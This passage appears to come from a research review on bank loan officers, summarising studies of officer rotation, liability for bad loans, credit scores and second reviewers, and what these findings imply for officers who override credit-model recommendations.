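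The farmers had no tax returns, financial reports or public credit history. Almost everything the officers knew about them was soft information, such as whether a farmer was honest or had relatives who would help in a bad year. The only credible hard information was whether a farmer had repaid earlier loans from the same bank. The officers had no machine recommendation to override.

The bank rotated its officers after about three years, in practice between 33 and 39 months. Every loan lasted a year, so officers could tell early on which loans would fall due under a successor.

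Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected tenure defaulted at a rate 10 percentage points higher than the officer's earlier loans. The difference was 18 points for the last three months and 22 points for the last month. Default here means only that the farmer missed the due date. This happened with 63% of all loans, and 27% stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to classify them as non-performing.

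These differences are adjusted for the officer's experience. In the six-month comparison, the default rate fell by about 0.6 points for every month an officer had served in the branch. If officers spread their lending evenly over their tenure, experience would have lowered the default rate by about 11 points by the last six months, roughly offsetting the increase near the handover. Loans from the last six months were therefore about as risky as the average earlier loan, though the officers' greater experience should have made them safer. In the last month, the increase was much larger than the gain from experience, so those loans were riskier than the average earlier loan.

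### Why both officers can neglect the same loan

The outgoing officer screens the farmer, and the incoming one has to monitor the loan and collect it. If the farmer defaults, the bank can't tell whether the first officer chose badly or the second failed to keep in touch. Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, where people who share responsibility for a result neglect their part because nobody can measure each person's contribution.

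Suppose careful screening lowers the chance of default by 20 percentage points, and careful monitoring lowers it by another 20. Each takes enough effort that an officer will do it only to save more than 10, and the bank imposes a penalty of 80 for a default. An officer who handles the whole loan saves 16 on average by screening carefully and another 16 by monitoring carefully, so he does both. If two officers handle the loan and the bank divides the penalty equally, each saves only 8. Neither makes the effort, and the chance of default is 40 points higher than with one officer.

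The bank could restore the incentive by charging each officer the full 80. But each would then also pay the full 80 when the cause was drought or the other officer's negligence. Few officers would accept such terms at a bank where most borrowers miss the due date.

The evidence that outgoing officers neglect loans is stronger than the evidence that incoming officers do. Bhowal and colleagues point out that loans from the 33rd and 36th months were almost equally likely to pass to a successor, so the first officer had similar reasons to neglect both. Loans from the 36th month nevertheless defaulted more often, and they spent longer under the new officer. The researchers describe this as only suggestive evidence of neglect by the new officer.

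### Other explanations for the Indian defaults

A handover could also increase defaults by ending a farmer's relationship with the officer, or by putting an inexperienced officer in charge. Bhowal and colleagues tested these explanations using officers who stayed longer than planned. An officer who expected to leave after 36 months might make a loan in month 26, assuming a successor would collect it. If the transfer came late, the same officer would still be there when the loan fell due in month 38.

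In the comparison with the most detailed controls, these loans defaulted 15 percentage points more often than loans that the officer had never expected to hand over. The farmer dealt with one officer throughout, so the difference cannot be due to a lost relationship or a new officer's inexperience. Evergreening, in which an officer hides a bad loan by issuing a new one to repay it, is also a less likely explanation, because an officer who was still in charge could have kept hiding the bad loan.

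Two other comparisons are less conclusive. Loans near the end of an officer's tenure performed worse even among farmers who had not borrowed from that officer the previous time, which suggests that broken relationships were not the only cause. To test for inexperience, Bhowal and colleagues compared loans that passed to a new officer after a scheduled transfer with loans that passed to one after an early, unscheduled transfer. A newcomer would have as much to learn in either case, but loans defaulted at least 17 percentage points more often after scheduled transfers, which officers had more opportunity to plan around.

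After early transfers, though, loans that changed hands still defaulted far more often than those that did not. The outgoing officers had less opportunity to plan their neglect, so something else must have contributed. It could have been poor monitoring by the new officer, inexperience, or a broken relationship.

When a transfer was delayed, farmers may also have known that the manager was due to leave. Indian officers encourage repayment partly by threatening to refuse the next loan, and that threat is less effective from someone who may be gone by planting season. Some farmers might therefore have stopped paying even if the manager had screened them carefully.

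### What a departing officer takes away

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured what borrowers lose when their loan officer leaves. They studied the small-business microcredit division of BancoEstado in Chile, which had 480 loan officers and 187,000 clients between 2006 and 2008. The officers estimated how much each client could afford to repay, often from facts that nobody formally recorded. A central department set a risk category that officers could not change. The study's data cover discretionary lending but do not include overrides.

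When an officer was absent, a client's chance of getting a new loan in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 6%. Clients applied less often, and the bank approved fewer of the applications it received. Interest rates did not change significantly. Only 11% of the clients whom a replacement officer turned down managed to borrow elsewhere.

The effects depended on why the officer had left. This table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column covers clients who were already more than 60 days late.

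| Reason for absence | New loan from the bank | Loan from another lender | Newly late payment | Default among late clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | −1.19 | +2.15 | +0.95 | No clear change |
| Maternity leave | −1.03 | No clear change | +0.76 | +8.54 |
| Dismissal | −1.77 | No clear change | +0.92 | +12.28 |
| Resignation | No clear change | No clear change | +1.16 | No clear change |

Officers who fell seriously ill usually could not brief a replacement. Their clients borrowed more from other lenders, which suggests that many of these clients were still acceptable risks and that the bank was losing good business.

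Officers who resigned typically gave a few weeks' notice. They also had a reason to cooperate, because most were moving to another bank in a small industry, where a reputation for abandoning a portfolio could hurt them. Their clients kept access to credit. This is the most encouraging result for a bank that rotates its officers, because a planned rotation also leaves time for a briefing, but it comes from only 15 resignations.

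Officers going on maternity leave had months to prepare, yet their clients also got fewer loans while the officers were away, partly because clients had applied for more loans in the month before the leave. Drexler and Schoar suggest that the officers arranged these earlier applications because they expected a replacement to have trouble judging their clients.

The dismissals are harder to interpret. The dismissed officers had little reason to help their successors, but they had probably also made worse loans, since defaults were already rising in the month before they left. The drop in lending to their clients could reflect lost information or a sensible correction. The Argentine theory would predict such a correction, because a new officer gains by exposing bad loans early.

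Late payments rose in all four cases, even when the officer had time and reason to pass on information. The new officer can learn from a briefing that a client is reliable, but can't inherit the client's loyalty that way. According to MIT News, Schoar argues that how a bank treats its customers affects how well they repay, and so the credit quality that the bank observes. A credit score based on repayments to a familiar officer may therefore be slightly too high after a handover.

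An officer's illness most hurt the borrowers about whom the bank had the least hard information. New loans fell about twice as much for smaller borrowers as for larger ones, and the fall was also larger for women and for clients with low credit scores. Clients with low scores are also the most likely to need a low-side override. If an officer's favorable opinion of them is lost at the handover, they have little else to support an application.

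Reassigning borrowers can also affect firms that keep their old officer. Goedde-Menke and Ingermann (2023) studied a wave of early retirements that forced a bank to redistribute borrowers, which left some of the remaining officers less specialized by industry. Defaults then rose among those officers' existing borrowers, because the officers produced poorer information about risk and lent too much. A bank that rotates officers could avoid some of this by reassigning borrowers to officers who already know their industry.

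Bank-level data are consistent with this but provide weaker evidence about the cause. Norden (2022), in *Labor turnover and bank risk*, found that Brazilian banks with higher staff turnover had faster loan growth and lower profits between 2003 and 2019, and attributed this to weaker institutional memory and less soft information. But turnover includes people who leave the bank, whereas an officer who rotates is usually still available to answer questions.

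### Whether a successor can check

Bhowal and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those from Argentina to the kind of information involved. In Argentina, an officer who took over a loan could read the firm's accounts and see whether it paid interest on time. In India, the new officer took over a loan to a farmer who had no written records, and no payment was due until the end of the loan. Nobody could show that the previous officer had failed to ask about the farmer's family or crops.

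The best evidence for this comes from borrowers' default records, the one thing an Indian successor could check. Among repeat borrowers, those whose loans passed to a new officer had an 11% lower rate of previous default than those whose loans did not. Officers approaching a transfer avoided borrowers with a bad record, which a successor could easily have pointed out, and appear to have neglected only what a successor couldn't check. Because this comparison is between loans at the same bank, differences between India and Argentina can't explain it.

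In Argentina, the officer's discretionary rating improved before a handover, but the rating built from hard information did not. The discretionary rating improved because a competent successor could discover the bad news and then support it with evidence. This does not quite match the distinction between hard and soft information, because soft information can become provable. A manager's dishonesty, for example, starts as an impression but can be proved if the next officer finds a false invoice.

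The two studies also measured different things. Hertzberg and colleagues looked mainly at how honestly officers described existing borrowers, and they found no significant change in default rates as a handover approached. Bhowal and colleagues looked at whether new loans were repaid. Rotation could make officers at the same bank more candid about existing loans and less careful with new ones. The Indian bank also based promotion mainly on years of service, so being exposed by a successor would have threatened an officer's career less than it did in Argentina.

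### Handovers and overrides

None of these studies tested rotation among officers who override a model, so we can only infer its effect on override quality. An approaching handover should make an officer more careful if the successor can test the reason for an override, but could make the officer less careful otherwise.

A written reason therefore helps only if it refers to something the next officer can verify. The next officer can check "The owner's son will contribute 2,000 a month from June" against the bank statements, but "The owner is reliable" will be as hard to challenge in a year as it is today. A verifiable reason also protects an honest officer when the borrower fails for some other reason, because the successor can see that the contributions arrived.

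Rotation provides almost no check on high-side overrides, because a rejected applicant leaves no loan for the officer's successor to examine. An officer worried about what a successor might find could even make more high-side overrides in the last months before a transfer.

Good low-side overrides may also lose some of their value when a new officer takes over. If the new officer can't confirm why a predecessor trusted a borrower, they may follow the model at renewal. In a similar case in India, farmers whose loans had passed between officers waited 33 to 40 days longer for their next loan and were 4 to 15 percentage points less likely to receive one within six months of repaying.

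The timing of handovers may also matter. In Argentina, the threat of rotation improved reports even when no rotation followed. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could reassign borrowers at random, which would preserve the threat while breaking fewer relationships. Random timing might also have reduced the neglect in India. In the earlier example, an officer who knows that a successor will take over saves 8 by screening carefully, which is too little to make screening worthwhile. If the chance of a handover is one in three, the officer saves 13.3 on average and does screen. The successor would still have too little reason to monitor the loans that changed hands.

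A lender with records of its overrides could look for these effects by comparing the default rate on each officer's low-side overrides by the number of months left before the expected transfer, while allowing for the officer's experience. It could then repeat the comparison separately for overrides with and without checkable reasons. If verifiability is what matters, default rates should rise as the transfer approaches only for overrides without checkable reasons.

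## Personal liability and career penalties for bad loans

When a borrower defaults, the bank records a loss and knows which officer made the loan, but it has no record of the interest it loses when an officer rejects someone who would have repaid. The bank can therefore punish officers only for bad loans, and if the penalties are severe, officers can protect themselves by lending less.

Economists have studied such penalties in China, India and the United States. They observed officers' ratings, lending and careers, but not overrides of a machine recommendation.

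### The safest decision for the officer

The lender in the earlier example gains $15,000 on a repaid loan and loses $60,000 on a default, so it wants to approve anyone whose chance of default is below 20%. Suppose its officers earn a fixed salary. An officer values making a loan at 2 points, because it counts a little in the annual review, and a default at minus 100 points, because it could lead to an inquiry. The officer will then approve only applicants whose chance of default is below 2%.

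Suppose 100 applicants each have a 90% chance of repaying, and the lender would expect to earn $750,000 by approving them all. An officer who refused them all would have no defaults on record, while one who approved them all would have about ten to explain.

An officer can deflect blame for a default by pointing to the model's recommendation. Suppose the officer's penalty for a default falls to 5 if the model recommended the loan, but stays at 100 if the officer overrode the model to make it. The next table shows two applicants about whom the officer has information that the model lacks.

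| Recommendation | Officer's estimate of repayment | Best decision for the lender | Officer's expected gain from approving | Officer's decision | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | Reject | +0.5 | Approve | $7,500 |
| Reject | 95% | Approve | −3 | Reject | $11,250 |

The officer follows the model in both cases despite knowing its recommendation is wrong. Blaming the officer equally for every default would correct only one of these mistakes. With a penalty of 100 per default, the officer would rightly reject the first applicant but would still reject the second. The officer's cut-off would match the lender's only if the penalty fell to 10, regardless of what the model recommended.

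### Signed ratings at a Chinese state bank

Until 2002, officers at a large state-owned Chinese bank jointly rated borrowers, and a branch executive signed the report. The bank then made individual officers sign for their ratings and could hold them liable for bad loans based on inaccurate ratings. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 loans from 2004 to 2006, leaving out the transition period.

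Officers rated firms from 1 to 8, with 8 the safest. They used accounts and repayment records, and talked to the firm's managers and customers and to local officials. A committee chaired by the branch president voted on each loan, so the study concerns the officers' internal ratings more than their decisions.

This table shows the share of loans that borrowers repaid in full and on time. It leaves out ratings 1 and 2, which officers almost never gave before the reform.

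| Rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 61.7% | 100% |

Before the reform, a firm rated 6 was less likely to repay on time than one rated 3, but afterwards the chance of repayment on time rose with each notch in the rating. After controlling for the firm's size, debts, profits and other recorded facts, one extra notch was associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of full repayment on time, compared with no effect before the reform.

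The bank also began to use the ratings when it set interest rates. Before the reform, a rating four notches better had no detectable effect on the interest rate, but afterward it lowered the rate by about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly 0.28 percentage points.

Qian and colleagues tested whether officers had known just as much before the reform but not written it down. They checked whether interest rates predicted repayment, since a well-informed bank would charge risky firms more even if its ratings were useless. Interest rates did not predict repayment before the reform. Afterward, loans with a rate one standard deviation higher were 2.7 percentage points less likely to be repaid on time.

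The ratings also show signs of caution. Officers gave the top rating to 10.6% of loans before the reform and only 1.5% afterward, although the borrowers' finances looked better on average. All 525 loans with the top rating after the reform were repaid on time, which suggests that officers used it only when they felt almost certain of repayment.

The researchers had no data on dismissals or demotions, so they could not show that the bank ever enforced the liability. They did find that the bank rewarded good results. Among 299 officers, those with a repayment rate 20 percentage points higher were 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted. Among officers with the same repayment rate, those with lower-rated borrowers were more likely to be promoted, so the bank did not push officers toward the safest firms.

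The study's main weakness is that all branches changed at about the same time, so there were no unreformed branches to compare them with. China had just joined the World Trade Organization, and its banks were preparing for foreign competition. The economy was booming, and the share of loans repaid on time rose from 54% to 87%. The reform also made individuals responsible for checking, approving and monitoring loans, so the rating officer's liability may not be the only reason ratings improved.

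The results held after adjusting for the number of competing banks nearby and the borrower's past loans with the bank. They also held for state-owned firms and other borrowers alike. The link between ratings and interest rates strengthened more in coastal provinces, where good repayment records improved an officer's chances of promotion more. But ratings did not become significantly better predictors of repayment there than inland.

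Ratings had more influence on interest rates when the officer and the branch president had worked together longer. A four-notch improvement in the rating lowered the interest rate by 0.34 standard deviations after 1.7 years together, and by 0.52 after 3.1 years. The researchers could not rule out every other explanation, but if familiarity is the cause, a bank that often rotates its officers may get less use out of what they report.

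### Fear of investigation in India

Employees of India's state-owned banks are legally public servants, so a bad loan could in principle count as embezzlement of public funds. *Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009) describes a period when the Central Vigilance Commission, a federal body, could investigate loan officers at every level. Pay rose mainly with seniority, and officers had no explicit reward for making good loans. An inquiry could last for years, during which the bank might transfer an innocent officer or pass them over for promotion.

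Bankers complained that fear of such inquiries was stopping them from lending. The commission replied that it advised major penalties in only 28% of cases, minor penalties in 32%, and a warning or exoneration in 40%. Those figures would not reassure an officer who feared the inquiry itself.

To test whether fear reduced lending, the researchers compared lending at branches where the bank had discovered a fraud with lending elsewhere, using quarterly records from about 43,000 branches between 1991 and 2006. Fear should have risen after a discovery, because the chance of another at the same branch the following year was 2.3 percentage points above the normal 0.08%. Some of these later cases probably involved the same culprits, but honest colleagues could also expect investigators to look through their loans.

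In the quarter after a discovery, credit growth at the branch was 3.7 percentage points lower than at other branches. Credit at the average branch grew by 3.5% a quarter, so lending at the affected branch had stopped growing. The shortfall reached nearly 20% after two years, and growth stayed significantly below normal for eleven quarters.

Fear may not explain all of this. Lending had grown unusually fast in the two quarters before the discovery, so some of the slowdown could be a return to normal. The branch may also have lost the officer who committed the fraud. Most of the paper's standard errors do not account for the correlation between one quarter's lending and the next. When the researchers corrected for this, the drop in the first quarter after discovery remained clear, but three of the eight quarterly estimates were no longer significant. A separate calculation puts the total decline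 over three years at only about 8%.

Other branches of the same bank in the same town provide a cleaner test of the effect of fear, because the fraud did not happen there. Their lending fell by 0.76% immediately, but the effect soon faded. This supports the bankers' account, but suggests that fear alone has a much smaller effect than the 20% figure implies.

Officers at the affected branches also moved toward safer industries. Banerjee and colleagues calculated how much of each branch's lending would be late if every loan performed like the average for its industry. That share fell by about 8 percentage points in the year after a discovery. Banerjee, Cole and Duflo (2004) had found that Indian banks were already lending too little to firms that could use credit profitably, so at least some of the missing loans were probably good ones.

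### Why fear can keep bad loans alive

An officer who fears punishment may lend less to new borrowers and more to failing ones. In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, this depends on whether the penalty grows with the size of the loss. In practice, the penalty seemed to grow very little. The commission published the penalties for 76 senior bankers it had found guilty of corruption, probably involving very large sums. Of the 76, 46 had their pay reduced and 21 lost their jobs.

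Suppose a firm owes 100 and cannot pay. The officer can report the default now or lend the firm 200, which pays off the old debt and gives the business a 40% chance of recovery. If every default carries the same penalty, the new loan cuts the officer's expected penalty by 40%. If the penalty is proportional to the loss, a default on the new loan doubles the penalty, so the expected penalty rises by 20% and the officer is better off reporting the default now.

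If the officer expects an investigation to be half as likely next year, the new loan again cuts the expected penalty by 40%, even when the penalty is proportional. A short period of scrutiny can therefore encourage officers to hide losses until it ends.

The Indian data fit this explanation loosely. Late credit jumped in the year of the discovery, fell the next year and rose again the year after. Officers may have rescued weak borrowers who failed anyway. But the fall was not statistically significant, and the initial jump probably occurred because investigators identified loans that were already bad. India's central bank also argued that bankers were reluctant to settle bad loans because they feared being charged with corruption.

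If these officers had a model, liability could give them good reason to accept its recommendations to reject new applicants. But they might override such a recommendation for a struggling borrower whose earlier loan they had approved, in order to postpone the default. A bank that looked only at its total number of low-side overrides could miss both changes because they could offset each other.

### What happens to corporate bankers in the US

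American corporate bankers can lose their jobs when borrowers fail, but the risk is modest. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017), in *Credit and Punishment*, took the names of 1,436 bankers from the signature pages of large corporate loan agreements and traced their careers through online profiles, using data from 1994 to 2014. The bankers negotiated these loans at their own discretion, and the study does not compare their decisions with a model's recommendations.

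After a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or was downgraded, its banker was nearly 50% more likely to leave the bank. About 5% of bankers left in a normal year, so the chance rose to roughly 7.5%. The effect was larger for defaults and bankruptcies than for downgrades, and larger at the bank that had arranged the loan than at banks that had only taken part.

Online profiles don't show whether a banker resigned or was fired, but those who left after a borrower's failure were more likely to take a lower position at their next employer, which suggests that many did not leave by choice. The difference remained in a comparison with bankers who had recently taken part in the same loans but had suffered no such failure.

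Banks were also more likely to promote their own bankers who made unusually many loans. Directors and people with more than ten years' experience were less likely to leave after a failure. Similarly, rotation had little effect on older officers in Argentina.

After a borrower failed, bankers put more covenants (conditions the borrower must keep, such as a limit on its debts) into new loan agreements. Their colleagues did the same to a lesser extent. Strict terms also helped protect a banker's job if the borrower later failed. The published version, *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020), also reports stricter covenants after failures and higher banker turnover, especially when the loans had loose terms.

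Stricter terms are not necessarily better. Gao and colleagues suggest that bankers may be protecting themselves by relying more on accounting figures that others can check and less on soft information. An officer who has a model could do something similar by accepting its recommendation to lend but cutting the amount or demanding collateral. This would be an override of the terms, and the lender would need to check whether it had reduced expected losses by more than it cost in lost interest and customers.

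### Rules that protect honest mistakes

China has tried to reduce officers' fear of lending to small firms. In 2019, its banking regulator allowed the bad-loan rate for small businesses to exceed the rate for all loans by up to three percentage points, according to China Banking News. A broader notice from August 2024, described in Reuters' *Chinese regulator announces penalty exemptions for employees in inclusive credit defaults* (2024), allows banks to exempt employees and managers from penalties for defaults on loans to small firms and low-income people, provided they carried out their duties. Banks may also set different bad-loan limits for branches in different regions.

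The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures on Strengthening the Financing Support for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) exempts staff who have broken no rules from liability as long as bad loans at their unit stay within a tolerated limit. This is simpler than investigating every default, but it makes an officer's protection depend partly on colleagues' loans. If a branch with 1,000 loans has a limit of 5%, an officer with one failed loan is covered when the branch has 45 failures, but might have to justify the decision individually when it has 55. In a recession, when careful officers most need protection, many branches could exceed their limits at the same time.

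Exempting officers from liability only if they did their duty could also favor the model, because an officer who followed its recommendation has an easy defense, while one who overrode it must show that the override was part of doing the job properly. The exemption therefore needs to define a diligent override. A later notice on small loans to people receiving official assistance, carried by GMT8 Press, instructs banks to detail when the exemption applies.

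China has also made it easier to renew loans. The National Financial Regulatory Administration's *国家金融监督管理总局关于做好续贷工作 提高小微企业金融服务水平的通知* (2024), a notice on renewals for small firms, lets a bank refinance an old loan with a new one without automatically downgrading it. The firm must be operating normally, have a good credit record and meet the bank's lending standards. If a firm doesn't meet these conditions, renewing its loan could be the evergreening that worried Banerjee and colleagues. The rule therefore relies heavily on the loan officer reporting the firm's condition honestly.

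It is hard to tell how much the exemption has changed lending, because the government was pressing banks to lend at the same time. According to Caixin Global's *China's Inclusive Finance Success Leaves Banks Burdened* (2025), small-business and similar loans could count for more than 10% of a branch's assessment at the major state-owned banks. The balance of these loans grew more than fivefold between 2017 and June 2024, before the August notice. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports that some banks inflated loan volumes and invented borrowers to meet their targets.

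A Zhejiang official quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Financial Regulator Promotes Bank Loans for Small Firms in Zhejiang Province* said that the number of people exempted there was rising every year. That could mean that officers were better protected, or just that more loans had failed. Caixin Global's *China Eases Small Business Loan Targets for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulator has removed its numerical targets for small-business lending, which may make the exemption's effect easier to judge. If officers had been lending mainly to meet targets, lending should weaken even with the exemption in place.

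India's experience suggests that written reassurance may not be enough. In 1999 the vigilance commission added to its manual a chapter on banks, which said that a loss need not always lead to an inquiry. Banerjee and colleagues found that discoveries of fraud reduced lending almost as much after the change as before. In April 2004 the government went further and removed lower-level loan officers from the commission's jurisdiction, but their paper does not measure the effect of this second change.

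More recently, India's finance ministry issued a staff-accountability framework for state-owned banks. It covers loans of up to 500 million rupees that turned bad from April 2022 onward, except in cases of fraud. The ministry told banks to complete their inquiries within six months and to give weight to an officer's past record. The deadline should shorten the uncertainty that bankers feared. An officer's good loans can also help their defense, though the officer gets no extra credit for lending to good borrowers whom a more timid colleague would have refused.

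### When responsibility produces information

The Chinese and Indian results can both be true of the same bank, which could know more about its borrowers while lending to fewer of them. Qian and colleagues could not tell whether liability made officers turn away good borrowers, because they did not observe rejected applications, and Banerjee and colleagues did not test whether frightened officers became better judges of risk.

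Still, officers in the two systems had different ways to protect themselves. Chinese officers who found a problem could lower the firm's rating and leave the committee to decide whether to lend at a higher price, so accurate reporting protected them. Indian officers could face an inquiry if a loan failed, even if they had assessed it honestly, so their safest choice was not to lend. Chinese officers could also be promoted for good results, while Indian officers had little to gain from taking a sensible risk.

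Separating the rating from the lending decision also makes some excessive caution visible. After the Chinese reform, the bank made 1,824 loans to firms in the two lowest rating categories, and about 69% were repaid in full and on time. If one officer's low-rated borrowers had repaid far more often than a colleague's, the bank could have asked whether that officer was too pessimistic. It would have had no repayment records to compare if it had rejected every low-rated firm.

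A lender with a model could likewise ask officers to record their own estimate of repayment separately from their decision. It could then hold them responsible for the accuracy of their estimates over many loans rather than for each default. This would reward officers for reporting bad news about applicants the model favors. But someone else would still need to approve some of the applicants an officer rated poorly, because otherwise the lender couldn't tell if the officer was too pessimistic.

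## Scores, second reviewers and written reasons as checks on the officer

Two loan officers each make 1,000 small loans. Of the first officer's borrowers, 120 default, and of the second's, 90. The first officer looks like the worse judge. But if a credit score had predicted 150 defaults for the first officer and 60 for the second, the first officer's borrowers did better than their scores implied and the second's did worse. (With only 100 loans each, gaps in the same proportion could easily be luck.)

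A score can act as a check on an officer even when the officer is free to override it. A manager can ask why an officer wants to lend to someone with twice the usual predicted chance of default, and an officer who expects that question has a reason to read the file. Lenders also check officers by having a second employee approve their assessments or by requiring them to explain their assessments.

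### Showing committees a score in Colombia

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomized trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to very small firms averaged less than $1,300. Its loan officers gathered information in person. For a small restaurant, an officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal. A committee of that officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then decided whether to lend, how much and for how long. Headquarters set the interest rate.

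A committee that couldn't decide could refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information. Both were expensive. Regional managers had a base wage four to eight times an officer's, and each supervised 15 to 80 offices. But committee members had little reason to avoid these costs, because their bonuses depended on the branch's loans and how well borrowers repaid them, regardless of who made the decision.

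The bank had hired consultants to build a model that estimated each applicant's chance of default. The model used only information already in the application file, including the officer's own opinions, such as how well organized the business seemed. It did not recommend approval or rejection, so the trial measured discretionary decisions rather than overrides.

The trial ran for four months in eight urban branches. A research assistant sat with each committee and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups just as the discussion began. The officer had already collected the information by then, so the group could not affect how carefully the officer prepared the application.

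| Group | Applications | What the committee had |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 335 | The file |
| Score first | 563 | The file and the score |
| Score later | 523 | The file for a provisional decision, then the score for a final one |

Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. A score raised that share by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided cases by about two fifths. Referrals to regional managers fell by 2.3 points, or about half. Requests for more information fell by 1.7 points, though the evidence for this is weaker.

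Committees also spent 0.76 minutes longer on each application, on top of an average of 4.7 minutes. The extra time went mainly to applications that were slow to evaluate anyway. The extra time and the extra decisions were concentrated among larger loans, so Paravisini and Schoar interpret the extra time as effort rather than distraction.

It is less clear how much the bank saved. Over 100 applications, meetings of three or four people took about 76 minutes longer in total, and the bank avoided roughly two referrals and two further rounds of information gathering. The extra time was worthwhile if each of those took several hours, but the researchers could not estimate their cost precisely.

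The gap between applications with and without a score was 8 points in the first month and had disappeared by the third. Committees began reaching more decisions even without a score, probably because they had learned to estimate the score from the file. If so, the four-month average understates the effect of introducing scores.

### Deciding before the score arrives

A score could help a committee by telling it something new or by summarizing a long file. It could also work as an incentive, because members know their colleagues will soon be able to compare their judgment with it. The researchers separated the incentive from the information by delaying the score in one group until the committees had made provisional decisions. Those committees had the same information as committees that would never see a score, except that they knew one was coming.

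The score affected these committees before they saw it. They reached a provisional decision on 3.9 percentage points more of their applications than committees with no score, and a final decision, after seeing the score, on 5.2 points more. About three quarters of the increase therefore came before they saw the score, although the two estimates are too close together for that fraction to be precise. Committees almost never changed a provisional decision once they had the score. If the score had worked only by informing them, they would have had no reason to think hard before it arrived, and would have made careless provisional decisions, or none, and revised them afterward.

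Members may also have been readier to make the early decisions because these were provisional and not binding. Final decisions, which were binding, were also more frequent, but members may have stuck to the opinion they had just stated. A fourth group that made provisional decisions without receiving a score afterwards would have shown how much the provisional step itself mattered.

Paravisini and Schoar also became less certain about why the incentive worked. In an earlier version, *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (2013), they called the result "uniquely consistent" with scores reducing the information gap between committee members. In 2015 they wrote that they could not identify the exact mechanism. Pay can't be the explanation, because bonuses did not depend on the score. Members may have hesitated to exaggerate a friend's or relative's prospects when a score was about to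 appear, or they may have felt safer deciding a hard case because they could point to the score if the loan failed.

An officer who stops favoring friends will make fewer bad low-side overrides, but one who uses the score as cover may stop making good ones.

### Whether the scores improved lending

The randomized comparison showed no detectable effect on defaults, loan size or the share of applications that led to a loan. But committees rejected about 1.2% of the applicants they decided on, compared with 0.3% otherwise. Since the bank made about as many loans as before, the additional applicants they rejected were probably ones a regional manager would otherwise have turned down.

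The evidence on profit comes from comparing the eight pilot branches with eight similar ones before, during and after the trial. The default rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the pilot branches; in the trial's no-score group, it was 9.5%. The bank also collected an extra 1.5 cents per dollar lent. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, and with just 16 branches, the reported standard errors may be too small.

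The research assistants were present for all three randomized groups, so they can't explain the differences between those groups. But they were only in the pilot branches, where committees may have taken more care because someone was watching. The trial is therefore much better evidence that scores help committees reach decisions than that scores make loans more profitable.

The BancaMia pilot offers some reassurance that people who see a score don't stop using what they know. Loans in the pilot branches performed slightly better than their scores predicted. If committees had begun to follow the score blindly, the loans should have performed no better than predicted, and perhaps worse. The score also predicted default about as well as before, which suggests that officers had not started tampering with the inputs. They had less reason to do so than officers at the European bank that Berg and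 colleagues studied, because BancaMia's score did not automatically reject anyone. Four months is also a short time to learn how to manipulate a model.

### Do officers' changes to a rating contain information?

In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied loan officers who could change a rating model's output. The study covers 10,568 ratings of 3,661 small firms by 580 officers at six Swiss regional banks, all using the same model. The model first calculated a financial score from the firm's accounts, age and repayment history. The officer then answered seven questions about the firm's management and outlook, and the model combined the score and the answers into a rating from 1 to 8, with 8 the safest.

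Officers could override this rating in either direction, by any number of notches, if they filed a report giving reasons. They did so 18% of the time. The study covers overrides of a machine-generated rating, not of a recommendation to lend, though the rating influenced the terms the bank could offer.

Two of the banks supplied default records, covering 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults. The most useful results concern firms with weak financial scores. The model ignored the officer's seven answers for these firms, so an officer could raise the rating only by overriding the model. About 12.5% of these firms defaulted within a year. When the officer had the final say, a firm whose rating the officer had raised by one notch was about 4 percentage points less likely to default than a firm with a similar financial score and an unchanged rating. On average, the officers' overrides contained information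 that the model lacked. The study doesn't show whether the banks made money from the overrides, since a better rating could mean a lower interest rate.

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2012) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Information or Insurance?*, which examined 6,669 assessments at nine Swiss banks. When new financial data would have changed a firm's rating, loan officers reversed the change about one time in five. Their discretionary changes had limited power to predict loan performance, and they were more likely to reverse a rating change when it had a larger effect on interest rates.

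Officers seem to have been keeping loan terms stable rather than simply trying to get cheaper loans for their clients, since they reversed rating improvements as readily as deteriorations. If one good year would raise a firm's rating from 5 to 6, an officer who holds it at 5 avoids cutting the interest rate and then raising it again after an ordinary year. This is harmless if the improvement is temporary, but if it lasts, the client pays too much. If the officer hides a lasting deterioration, the bank charges too little.

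Both findings can be true. An officer may know which firms are sounder than their accounts suggest and still resist most year-to-year changes in ratings to avoid friction with the borrower. A lender could check for this by comparing default rates among firms whose overrides restored last year's rating with those among firms whose overrides gave them a new one.

More recent evidence also suggests that ratings contain private information. *If You Don't Know Me by Now* (Claessens, Ongena and Wang, 2025) used Federal Reserve data to extract the private information in banks' internal ratings of private firms, and found that it was related to loan terms and performance. What banks learned from a relationship peaked after about five years, longer than the three years officers in Argentina were supposed to keep a borrower. The study is about internal ratings rather than overrides, and it measures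 how long a firm has been with the bank, which may be longer than it has been with any one officer.

### When a second person must approve

At the six Swiss banks, a credit officer had to approve 77% of the ratings. The amount the bank lent affected loan officers' pay, directly or through their performance reviews, but did not affect credit officers' pay. Each bank's rules based the approval requirement on the loan officer's rank and the amount at stake, so loan officers knew in advance whether someone would check their work. Brown and colleagues left out banks where an override itself triggered a review, because there the review would have been a result of the officer's behavior rather than a possible cause.

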